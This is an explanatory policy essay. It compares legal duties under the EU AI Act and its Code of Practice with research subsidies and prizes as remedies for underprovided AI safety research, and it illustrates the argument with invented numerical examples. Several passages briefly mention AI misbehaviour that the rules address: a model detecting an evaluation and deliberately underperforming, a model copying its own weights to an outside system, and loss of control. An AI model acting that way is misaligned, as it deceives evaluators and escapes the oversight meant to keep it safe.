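# Regulation or direct research incentives for underprovided AI safety technology

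## Why AI safety technology may be underprovided, and two ways governments respond

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The main examples today are the large generative models behind chatbots and coding agents. The companies that develop these models decide how much to spend on safety technology, meaning the methods and tools that make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Several economists and legal scholars expect them to spend less on it than society would want. Governments can respond by imposing legal duties, as the European Union has done in its AI Act, or by funding safety research, and people who agree that companies spend too little often disagree about how governments should respond.

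In December 2024, three economists at ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, argued that too little money goes into AI safety because developers capture much of the value when their models become more capable but bear only a fraction of the cost when safety fails (Rehse, Valet and Walter 2024, *Safe AI Made in the EU*). In their reading, EU policy restricts and penalises unsafe AI, and EU innovation programmes support AI in general, but no programme specifically rewards a breakthrough in safety. The "AI Factories" widen access to computing power, and "GenAI4EU" promotes productive uses of generative AI. The "Large AI Grand Challenge", a competition for start-ups, funded no start-up that said it intended to make fundamental progress on safety.

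The argument depends on AI safety needing breakthroughs. If known methods were enough to make models safe, a government could simply order companies to use them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes many methods, all imperfect. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as some virology papers, from a model's training data, but filtering such large datasets is expensive and error-prone. They can also add content filters that screen requests to the finished model and its answers, though some attacks still get through. Researchers are also working on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model's internal computations lead to its outputs, but current techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions. Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet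 a numerical reliability threshold, while computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurance that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Some of the safety technology that society wants therefore does not exist, and somebody has to pay for inventing it.

### Harm to outsiders and knowledge spillovers

A technology is underprovided when the market produces less of it than would be best for society, given its cost. AI safety technology may be underprovided for two separate reasons, and a remedy for one can fail to address the other.

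The more familiar cause is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Rehse, Valet and Walter give larger examples, such as disinformation campaigns, easier access to details about biochemical weapons, and small errors in healthcare or the courts that do great damage because so many people rely on the same system. Many of these harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them. Competition weakens it further, since a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

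The other cause is knowledge spillover, in which others gain from research they did not pay for. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that, for innovation generally, whoever discovers a method first pays the fixed cost of the search, and that copying or building on a known invention is easier than creating it. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel (2026) applies the point to safety in *Catalytic Regulation*, writing that a laboratory that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability bears the cost of development and cannot stop its competitors from adopting the result.

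An invented example shows how the two causes combine. Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and a new safety method would cost €10 million to invent. Each developer that used it would prevent €6 million of harm, so the method is worth €30 million to society. But victims bear most of the harm, so each developer would save only €1 million by using the method, and none will spend €10 million to invent it. If a law made every developer pay in full for the harm its models cause, the saving would rise to €6 million, which is still less than €10 million. The law would remove the externality but not the spillover, because the other €24 million of benefit would go to the four rivals, who can copy the method for nothing. Licence fees, a joint project or public money could cover the rest of the cost.

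Weil (2024) makes the same distinction in *The limits of liability*. Weil wants developers' liability for harm to be the centrepiece of AI governance but does not expect it to produce enough safety research, so the essay also suggests prizes, other public subsidies and private philanthropy. Liability also does not capture the whole externality, because election misinformation is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim, and a large enough disaster would cause more damage than a court could make a company pay for.

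Weil is describing what economists call a public good. It is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that much of the knowledge from safety research has both properties, although the computing power, funding and specialists the research requires have neither. Public goods encourage free-riding, in which a company or country holds back its own spending because it expects to use what others find. When enough of them do this, too little is spent in total.

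Some safety research doesn't fit this description because it also makes a better product. Customers want a coding assistant that does what they ask, and Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that competition for those customers may lead firms to make AI more controllable, even if they give no thought to safety. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings of their answers. Because it is meant to make models helpful as well as harmless, firms have commercial reasons to pay for it.

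It is uncertain how far commercial incentives lead companies to provide safety. Arbel recalls that Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from them, whereas Volvo let competitors use its three-point belt in 1959 and built a brand on safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a September 2026 essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, that fully addressing the risks required more than such competition.

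A firm can also keep a method secret. The method is then non-rival but excludable, which economists call a club good. Secrecy restores some of the incentive to invent, because the inventor keeps the advantage. It also leaves rivals' models without the improvement, so slower diffusion offsets the public's gain from the extra research. Arbel warns that the more safety wins customers, the more reason companies have not to share their methods. The security expert Bruce Schneier believes this has already happened. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he calls the trade-offs between safety and performance "tightly held secrets" of competing companies and wants funding for open-source tools. Governments may also have reasons for secrecy. Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety measures also advance a model's capabilities, and that states may hesitate to share those measures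 with other states.

The shortfall should therefore vary a good deal by type of research. It is probably small for research that stops a coding agent from making mistakes, and much larger for research on removing a model's knowledge of biological hazards, which protects strangers and which few customers would pay extra for.

### Banning, taxing and rewarding

Rehse, Valet and Walter sort the possible policies into banning, taxing and rewarding. A ban keeps a kind of AI out of use, entirely or in certain areas, until it meets a safety standard. Taxing covers anything that puts a price on harm, including product liability, which works as a tax on unsafe systems because their makers expect to compensate victims. Rewarding means paying for safety innovation directly. They accept that any of the three could in principle produce the missing breakthroughs. The first company to meet a strict standard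 has the market to itself for a while, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to look for ways to avoid them. They class the AI Act as mostly banning and taxing, since it forbids some uses outright and its documentation and testing duties provide a basis for liability claims.

Rewards come in two forms. One is push funding, which pays for research effort in advance, whatever the result, usually through grants and tax credits. In March 2025 Axios (2025) reported on a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, for a 25% tax credit on companies' investment in AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on such research than in the year before and publish its findings. By requiring publication, the government would pay for the spillover that a private firm would prefer to avoid.

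Pull funding pays only for a result. One form is the advance market commitment, a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy or subsidise it if it meets set criteria. Donors used one for a pneumococcal vaccine. They guaranteed a fixed price for purchases of a vaccine that worked, which lowered the risk for companies that invested in it. Rehse compares safe AI to certain vaccines in *Safe Generative AI*, a ZEW press release on the proposal. Society wants both, but developers left to themselves have not supplied enough safe AI.

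Under pull funding, the company bears the risk of failure, and the government does not need to know in advance who will succeed or how. But the government must define success precisely enough to know when to pay. Push funding avoids this requirement, but the government also pays for projects that fail. The ZEW economists favour pull funding and propose paying the first developer to reach each of a series of safety milestones.

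### Who relies on rules, who on incentives, and who on both

Those who put rules first think that a heavy enough legal duty will be enough to get companies to do the research. Fortune (2023) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in September 2023. Under his proposal, governments would set red lines, immediately remove from the market any system that crossed one, and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue. Russell expected this to create "a huge incentive" for companies to design systems that stay within the lines. Unlike the companies in the example of the five developers, a company that could lose its market would weigh the €10 million against its whole business, and might find the method worth inventing even if rivals copied it.

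In a January 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said that companies working towards superintelligence must prove that it is safe and benefits people. Russell conceded that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, gave similar evidence to the Canadian parliament's ethics committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Tegmark wants AI companies to innovate and then show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, as firms in other powerful industries do. If no existing method can meet such a test at acceptable cost, the requirement becomes a technology-forcing rule, and firms must invent a new method to comply.

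Others reach the same position because of how large the harm could be. Liability insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that no one could pay for a catastrophe, which leaves only licensing, independent testing before deployment and the power to halt an activity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the belief that a country gains security by dropping safety oversight to win an AI race. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, called transparency alone "no longer sufficient" in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked governments to play a larger part.

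A second group favors incentives because it considers strong rules politically infeasible, at least in the United States. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directs federal agencies and states to remove regulatory barriers. They describe the traditional tools as "largely unavailable" because policymakers believe they would hobble only American firms. They propose tax incentives that make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, had made a similar argument a year earlier in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), proposing an internationally financed Global Alignment Fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Fox thought the fund could win support across parties as a matter of national security, and that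 countries without leading AI companies could join. Fox also argued that even a large effort that failed would be useful, because policymakers would learn that the problem might have no solution.

Neither Fox nor Arbel offers incentives as a permanent replacement for rules. Fox wants them while doing more is not politically feasible. Arbel expects them to produce the tests and good practices that a later law could require, and that courts could meanwhile treat as the standard of reasonable care.

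The political premise has shifted since they wrote. In June 2026 Amodei said that weaker measures such as transparency laws had "felt like all that was possible", and argued that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. After the November 2026 congressional elections, Wiblin judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thought it would be much harder to override a presidential veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. The premise was also specific to the United States. The EU has already legislated, so a European case for incentives needs a different argument.

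Bryan and Teodoridis argue that regulation could hinder safety research even if every legislature were willing to act. Regulators do not know which line of research will be safest, and a rule that restricts experiments may block the work that would have solved the problem. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with users' intentions, in which case a cap on model size would hold back safety as well as capability. They also note that by 1962 US nuclear regulators were accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry then settled on light water reactors, which even contemporaries did not consider the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

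They propose a milder remedy than their diagnosis might suggest. They accept bans for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. For other harms they prefer liability after the event, but warn that firms innovate too little if liability is too strong. They want governments to encourage joint research by companies and universities, partly because safety work may be easier to motivate outside the private sector, but they do not propose a subsidy for it.

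Rehse, Valet and Walter want both instruments. They call the EU's mixture of bans, liability and support for innovation sensible, given how uncertain the harms are, and they accept some extra complexity to avoid depending on a single mechanism. But they object that the mixture's rewards go to AI in general, not to safety in particular. Weil also combines liability with prizes or subsidies. The example of the five developers shows why this combination appeals to people who take both causes of underprovision seriously. Full liability alone leaves the inventor €4 million short. A prize of €10 million would get the method invented, but without liability each rival still saves only €1 million by using it, and won't use it if installing it costs more than that.

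## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose model providers

Whether a legal duty leads to new safety technology depends heavily on its wording. The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Most of these duties are in Articles 51 to 55, and AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces their text as adopted. In July 2026 the EU amended many other parts of the Act through its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left these five articles unchanged.

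### Which models the duties cover

A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. This includes companies based outside the EU, which must appoint a representative inside it. The Act defines these models loosely, as showing "significant generality" and handling many distinct tasks, so the AI Office has set a working threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

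The duties that matter most for safety technology apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, list examples including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, failures of human control and models that copy themselves. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties.

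Under Article 51, as it stood in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact" capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the leading models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Performing that many would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. It can also decide to add a model to the group based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can reach.

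A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can happen before training ends. In the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the argument succeeds, the company is exempt from the stricter duties, which in principle gives it a small incentive to build a model that is harmless by design. But safety work doesn't keep a model below the threshold, because the threshold is based on computation.

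### Duties, fines and the research exemption

Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces, gives every provider four duties, none of which requires it to make its model safer. The provider must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to regulators on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

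Article 55 adds four obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing the model. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should evaluate the model in particular before its first release, and that either their own staff or independent outsiders may do the testing.

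A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, by meeting that standard once it exists, or by persuading the Commission that some other method is adequate.

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A company with €10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of €300 million. Russell proposed a higher maximum of 10% of revenue. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost the company far more than the fine. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market before August 2025 comply.

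These rules do not cover much of a company's research. In the 2024 text that AGORA reproduces, Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that companies use for research or prototyping before release. These exclusions help safety research because, for example, a university group can train a deliberately deceptive model to study deception without having to document it as a product.

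It is unclear whether the Act's obligations cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally to help build its successor. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. But according to Recital 97 in the Council of the European Union's text, the obligations begin when a company places a model on the market, and they exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the obligations. Lawyers dispute how the exemption applies to incidents during testing.

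### How the Code of Practice applies the duties

Article 55 is only a few sentences long. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments, and the Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

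A signatory first writes a safety and security framework. For each systemic risk, the framework normally defines tiers of model capability and the safeguards the company would need at each. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and reassesses the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market.

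Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, which must include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

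The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it writes itself but has to justify. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that attackers may bypass. Under Measure 4.2, the company goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and where necessary it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model.

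The company explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, describe the limits of its safeguards, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The company generally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

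Reporting deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Each period starts when the company learns its model was involved.

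The Code requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of such evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they generally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

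According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt from outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends on comparable benchmark scores and on characteristics such as architecture, and usually only a company that built both models has enough information to show it. The exemption for similar models also lifts the duty to give outsiders free access after release. This exemption saves effort on minor updates, but it gives a company a mild reason to stay close to a design it has already assessed. A model with a new architecture would probably need outside evaluation again, even if the company chose that architecture because it is easier to make safe.

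### Whether the duties require new methods

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best available filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and that a company considers the risk acceptable only if the filter blocks 99%. If the law requires the state of the art, the company can install the 95% filter and release the model, but if the law requires acceptable risk, the company has to wait, limit access to vetted customers, or develop a better filter. A duty to keep risk acceptable can therefore force invention, unlike a duty to use the state of the art, provided that waiting or limiting access would cost the company more than the research.

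Article 55 mostly requires existing methods. Its evaluation duty refers to "standardised" tools, and a tool must exist and be fairly widely used before anyone can standardise it. The duty to mitigate systemic risk sets no level to which risk must fall, and Article 55 does not forbid companies from releasing a model whose remaining risk is high. The cybersecurity duty does refer to a result, an "adequate" level of protection, but the related recital suggests access controls, security policies and "established solutions". Incident reports may show where new methods are needed, but they do not oblige anyone to develop them.

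The Code (Samwald et al.) applies the state-of-the-art standard to the framework, to model evaluations and to the methods for modelling and estimating risk. It usually requires "at least" the state of the art, so the minimum rises over time. Once a better evaluation method becomes part of the state of the art, all signatories must use something at least as good, and they may have to update their Model Reports if the new method casts doubt on their earlier assessments.

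In the example of the five developers, such a rule would help once the new method exists, because all five would have to use it even if installing it cost more than the €1 million each would save. The rule would not get the method invented, because the method is not part of the state of the art until somebody has spent the €10 million.

The Code's security commitment gives signatories more freedom to develop new defences. They choose which attackers their defences should withstand, and they may replace the Code's listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. This lets them use cheaper or better measures if they have them, or follow the list if they don't.

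Measure 4.2 comes closest to a technology-forcing rule, because a company may not release a model if it cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level with known methods. Measure 5.1 also pushes companies to improve their methods by setting a performance standard that requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Some attacks still get through the filters that companies use today.

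Measure 5.1 calls for "appropriate" safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. If no existing safeguard is suitable, arguably only a new one is appropriate. In its framework, the company has to forecast when it will reach the next tier and which safeguards that tier requires, which gives it some warning of what it will need. In the Model Report, it also describes any new safeguards it plans for future versions.

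Several features of the Code weaken this pressure. The company writes its own acceptance criteria, and the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. A company whose safeguards fall short can improve them, or it can argue for a more lenient criterion and see whether the AI Office objects. It can also comply without inventing anything, since the Code's examples of safeguards include giving access only to vetted users and initially withholding the model's weights.

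Measure 4.2 also binds only companies that sign the Code. Other companies have to show by other adequate means that they meet Article 55, which contains no such condition for release. The July 2026 amendments removed a sentence that let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Such approval might have given the condition more weight among companies that had not signed.

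EU legislators have written an outcome test into the Act itself for one narrow kind of harm. The new European Union regulation bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as any system that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" it. According to the regulation's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company whose filter is the best available but still lets too much through has not met that test. However, under the recitals, the measures need only be reasonable for the particular system. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Article 55 contains no comparable test for biological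 weapons or loss of control, although the harm could be far greater.

### Who pays for safety research and who shares it

Articles 51 to 55 do not require providers to fund safety research or share their findings with other companies. The Code goes slightly further. Measure 8.2 requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage systemic risk. That money pays for compliance and may pay for some research, but the Code sets no minimum. Companies also contribute in kind to other people's research by giving outside evaluators free access. The Code's examples of monitoring methods include paying outsiders who find flaws and supporting academic study of the model, but signatories only have to consider these examples.

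The disclosure rules do little to spread new methods. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The AI Office receives the full versions but must keep them confidential, so it could learn of a valuable safety method that rival companies never hear about.

The Code's recitals encourage safety innovation. One recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Another states that the chapter should encourage signatories to advance the state of the art in safety and security. Its example is a method that reduces biosecurity risk without unduly weakening a model's useful biomedical abilities, which it acknowledges takes more effort than a blunter method. If a company shows that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient,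 the method should count as an advance in the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". The company would gain recognition and keep its own savings, but the recitals provide no money or exclusive rights, and wider adoption would also benefit rivals who had not paid to develop the method.

The Act's support for research and innovation mostly has aims other than safety. Recital 142 encourages member states to fund AI that improves accessibility, reduces inequality or helps to meet environmental targets. Articles 57 and 58 provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before release. One purpose of the sandboxes is to help develop tools for testing and explaining AI systems, and measures that reduce risks to society. This is the closest the Act comes to supporting safety technology, but the sandboxes offer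 supervision and legal guidance rather than research money. The July 2026 amendments gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set them up. The EU's research programmes have separate budgets, but the text of the Act supports the complaint by Rehse, Valet and Walter that EU rules do not specifically reward a breakthrough in safety.

California has gone a little further in combining regulation with support for research. Its SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and for AI that is safe, ethical and equitable, but this part takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute could make research cheaper for universities that cannot afford large amounts of computing power, though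 the law does not reserve it for safety research. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar safety and reporting duties without a research programme.

### Criticisms of the text

The legal scholars Michael Veale and João Pedro Quintais have criticised the duties on general-purpose models as unclear. Article 55, for example, does not specify how much mitigation is enough, what makes cybersecurity adequate, or who decides that a testing protocol is standardised. The Code often addresses these points with the term "appropriate", whose definition ranges from accepted practice to methods beyond the state of the art. Two companies could therefore plan very different research budgets under the same clause.

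Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responds by pointing to the law's adaptability. General wording lets the requirements rise without new legislation, because companies have to keep up with the state of the art and the Commission can change the computing threshold. A law that named today's filters would soon be out of date and might lock the industry into using them, much as US nuclear regulators once favoured proven reactor designs. This answers the criticism fairly well if the aim is to spread good methods. It is less convincing if the aim is to encourage invention, because a company deciding whether to spend three years on a new method needs some idea of what the regulator will demand at the end.

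Other critics worry about false confidence. A company can complete every step, file a long report and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by requiring a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and by counting it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. But the company chooses the size of the margin and may run many of the tests itself. Requiring state-of-the-art evaluations also guarantees little if the best ones available are poor.

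Supporters tend to compare the Code with what companies did before it. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, called it a powerful incentive for developers to adopt measurably safer practices. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, saw the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. Both assessments date from July 2025, before the duties applied. They are compatible with the view that the law spreads existing methods more than it creates new ones, since a minimum standard can bring the least careful companies up to the level of the most careful without requiring the latter to do anything new.

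## What economic models say about safety duties and research subsidies

The example of the five developers left out most of the cost of adopting a new safety method, which can decide whether a policy works. Suppose three equal firms sell AI models. A safety method would cost €60 million to develop once and €40 million for each firm to adopt. Each firm that adopts it saves €30 million, perhaps because it has fewer accidents to put right, and prevents €50 million of harm to outsiders. If all three adopt it, the method prevents €240 million in losses at a total cost of €180 million, so society gains €60 million.

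Without any policy, no firm would adopt the method, because that would mean paying 40 to save 30. So no firm has a reason to develop it.

If the government pays 60 for the research and publishes the result, each firm still loses 10 by adopting the method, so no firm uses it and the government's money is wasted.

Suppose instead that the government charges firms for the harm they do to outsiders, through a tax or through liability. Adopting the method now saves a firm 80 and costs it 40, so all three would adopt it if it existed. But the firm that develops it must spend 60 on research to gain 40 from adoption, while its rivals can copy it and gain 40 each without paying for the research. Each firm therefore waits for another to develop it, and meanwhile all three pay the charge and outsiders are still harmed.

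With both the charge and the subsidy, one firm develops the method and all three adopt it. The developer expects to gain 40 from using the method, so a subsidy of more than 20 is enough to make spending 60 on development worthwhile.

| Policy | Does anyone develop the method? | Do firms adopt it? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0 |
| Research subsidy alone | Yes | No | −60 |
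| Charge for harm alone | No | They would, but it does not exist | 0 |
| Both | Yes | All three | 60 |

The subsidy becomes unnecessary if the developer can license its method to rivals for a fee. With the charge in place, each rival gains 40 by adopting the method, so each would pay up to 40 for a licence. A fee of just over 10 from each would cover the developer's shortfall of 20. The developer needs a patent or a secret that rivals cannot work around, and the rivals need some way to judge the method before they buy it. Licensing cannot replace the charge, because without the charge a rival loses 10 by adopting the method even if the licence is free.

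A strict condition for selling can also achieve what both policies are meant to achieve. Suppose the law bars any firm from selling a model that lacks the method. A firm that develops and adopts it pays 100 and saves 30, so it will go ahead if its market is worth more than the net cost of 70 in profit. If the market is worth only 50 to each firm, none will go ahead alone and all three may leave the market, even though a joint project would cost them a net 90 in total and protect profits of 150. The condition can also lead firms to develop a method that isn't worth having. If the method spared outsiders only 20 per firm, society would lose 30 by developing it, but a firm with a valuable enough market would develop it anyway. Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice would work like this condition only if the AI Office held companies to strict criteria for acceptable risk.

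### Two market failures and two instruments

Economists developed this argument in detail for pollution. In *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) call technology that reduces pollution "doubly underprovided", because of both an externality and a spillover. A pollution tax strengthens the incentive to invent by raising the total return, of which inventors keep a share. But it doesn't stop rivals from copying, so the economists expect the best policy to include direct support for research.

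In theory, firms can also do too much research. If an invention mainly takes profits away from rivals, several firms may spend heavily competing for them. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge this effect but cite evidence that spillovers usually outweigh it.

They also consider what to do when a government refuses to regulate pollution, as the United States largely did with greenhouse gases at the time. In that case, supporting technology is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs, though it can be an expensive substitute for regulation. Fox and Arbel reason similarly when they propose incentives for AI safety because strong rules look politically infeasible.

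Another reason to support research is that governments find it hard to commit to future rules. If a government announces strict rules that will take effect in ten years, hoping that companies will start their research now, companies may not believe the announcement because a later government can change the rules. A grant, by contrast, pays out today. AI companies have grounds for similar doubts, since the EU amended large parts of the AI Act about two years after adopting it.

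*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) added the question of what researchers choose to work on. In its model of economic growth, producers use "clean" and "dirty" inputs, and research can improve either kind. *Endogenous green technology innovation and diffusion with strategic international spillovers* describes two forces that guide the choice: research pays better when it improves an expensive input, and when it improves one with a large market. An established dirty technology can therefore attract most of the research and pull further ahead. The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, so that the tax doesn't have to be excessively high. Delay does harm because it leaves clean technology with further to catch up.

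In this model, temporary taxes and subsidies are enough when clean inputs can easily replace dirty ones, as solar panels can replace coal plants. That condition fits AI safety less well, because a method for detecting deception usually has to work inside a capable model and cannot replace it. Safety research might then need support for as long as companies keep building more capable models.

*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six policies in a model of US electricity production. In the first stage, which lasts five years, firms can invest in research and gain experience with renewable energy. In the second, which lasts 20 years, they benefit from the lower costs. A price of $7 per ton of carbon dioxide cut emissions by 4.8%. Fischer and Newell then set each of the other policies at the level that achieved the same cut, and compared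 the costs to the economy.

| Policy | Level needed for a 4.8% cut | Cost relative to the emissions price |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions price | $7 per ton | 1.00 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of power, with trading | 765, later 743 tons per gigawatt-hour | 1.41 |
| Tax on power from fossil fuels | 0.83 cents per kilowatt-hour | 1.61 |
| Required share of renewable power | 6.0%, later 9.6% | 2.04 |
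| Subsidy for renewable power | 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.47 |
| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 88% of research spending | 12.49 |

The research subsidy does badly because it gives nobody a reason to burn less coal until renewable energy has become cheap. Almost the entire emissions cut has to come in the second stage, which requires raising annual research spending to about 41 times its original level. When Fischer and Newell varied their assumptions, the research subsidy's relative cost ranged from 3.49 to 44.46, but it was always the most expensive policy. It cost least when innovators kept only a quarter of the benefit of their research, because the subsidy then corrected a larger spillover.

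The research subsidy works much better when combined with other policies. Fischer and Newell combined an emissions price with a 50% research subsidy and a small subsidy for gaining experience with renewable power. The emissions price needed for the same 4.8% cut fell from $7.00 to $4.50 a ton, and the annual cost of $240 million became a gain of $40 million. Nearly all the savings came from the research subsidy, but the emissions price still caused most of the cut. On its own, a 50% research subsidy reduced emissions by only 1.4%.

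In the electricity model, the government should pay a share of research costs equal to one minus the share of the benefit that innovators keep. The 50% subsidy follows from the assumption that innovators keep half. In the example of the three firms, the developer keeps 40 of a total gain of 120, or one third, so the rule gives a subsidy of two thirds of the research cost, or 40. That is more than the 20 the developer needs, because the example has a single project of fixed size, whereas firms in the electricity model decide how much research to do.

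In the electricity model, a research subsidy can work alone if it makes renewable power cheaper than coal, because producers then switch without a tax. In the three-firm example, research that cut the cost of adoption from 40 to 25 would have the same effect, since each firm would then gain 5 by adopting the method. The argument for needing both instruments is therefore weakest for safety methods that could become cheap enough for firms to profit from adopting them.

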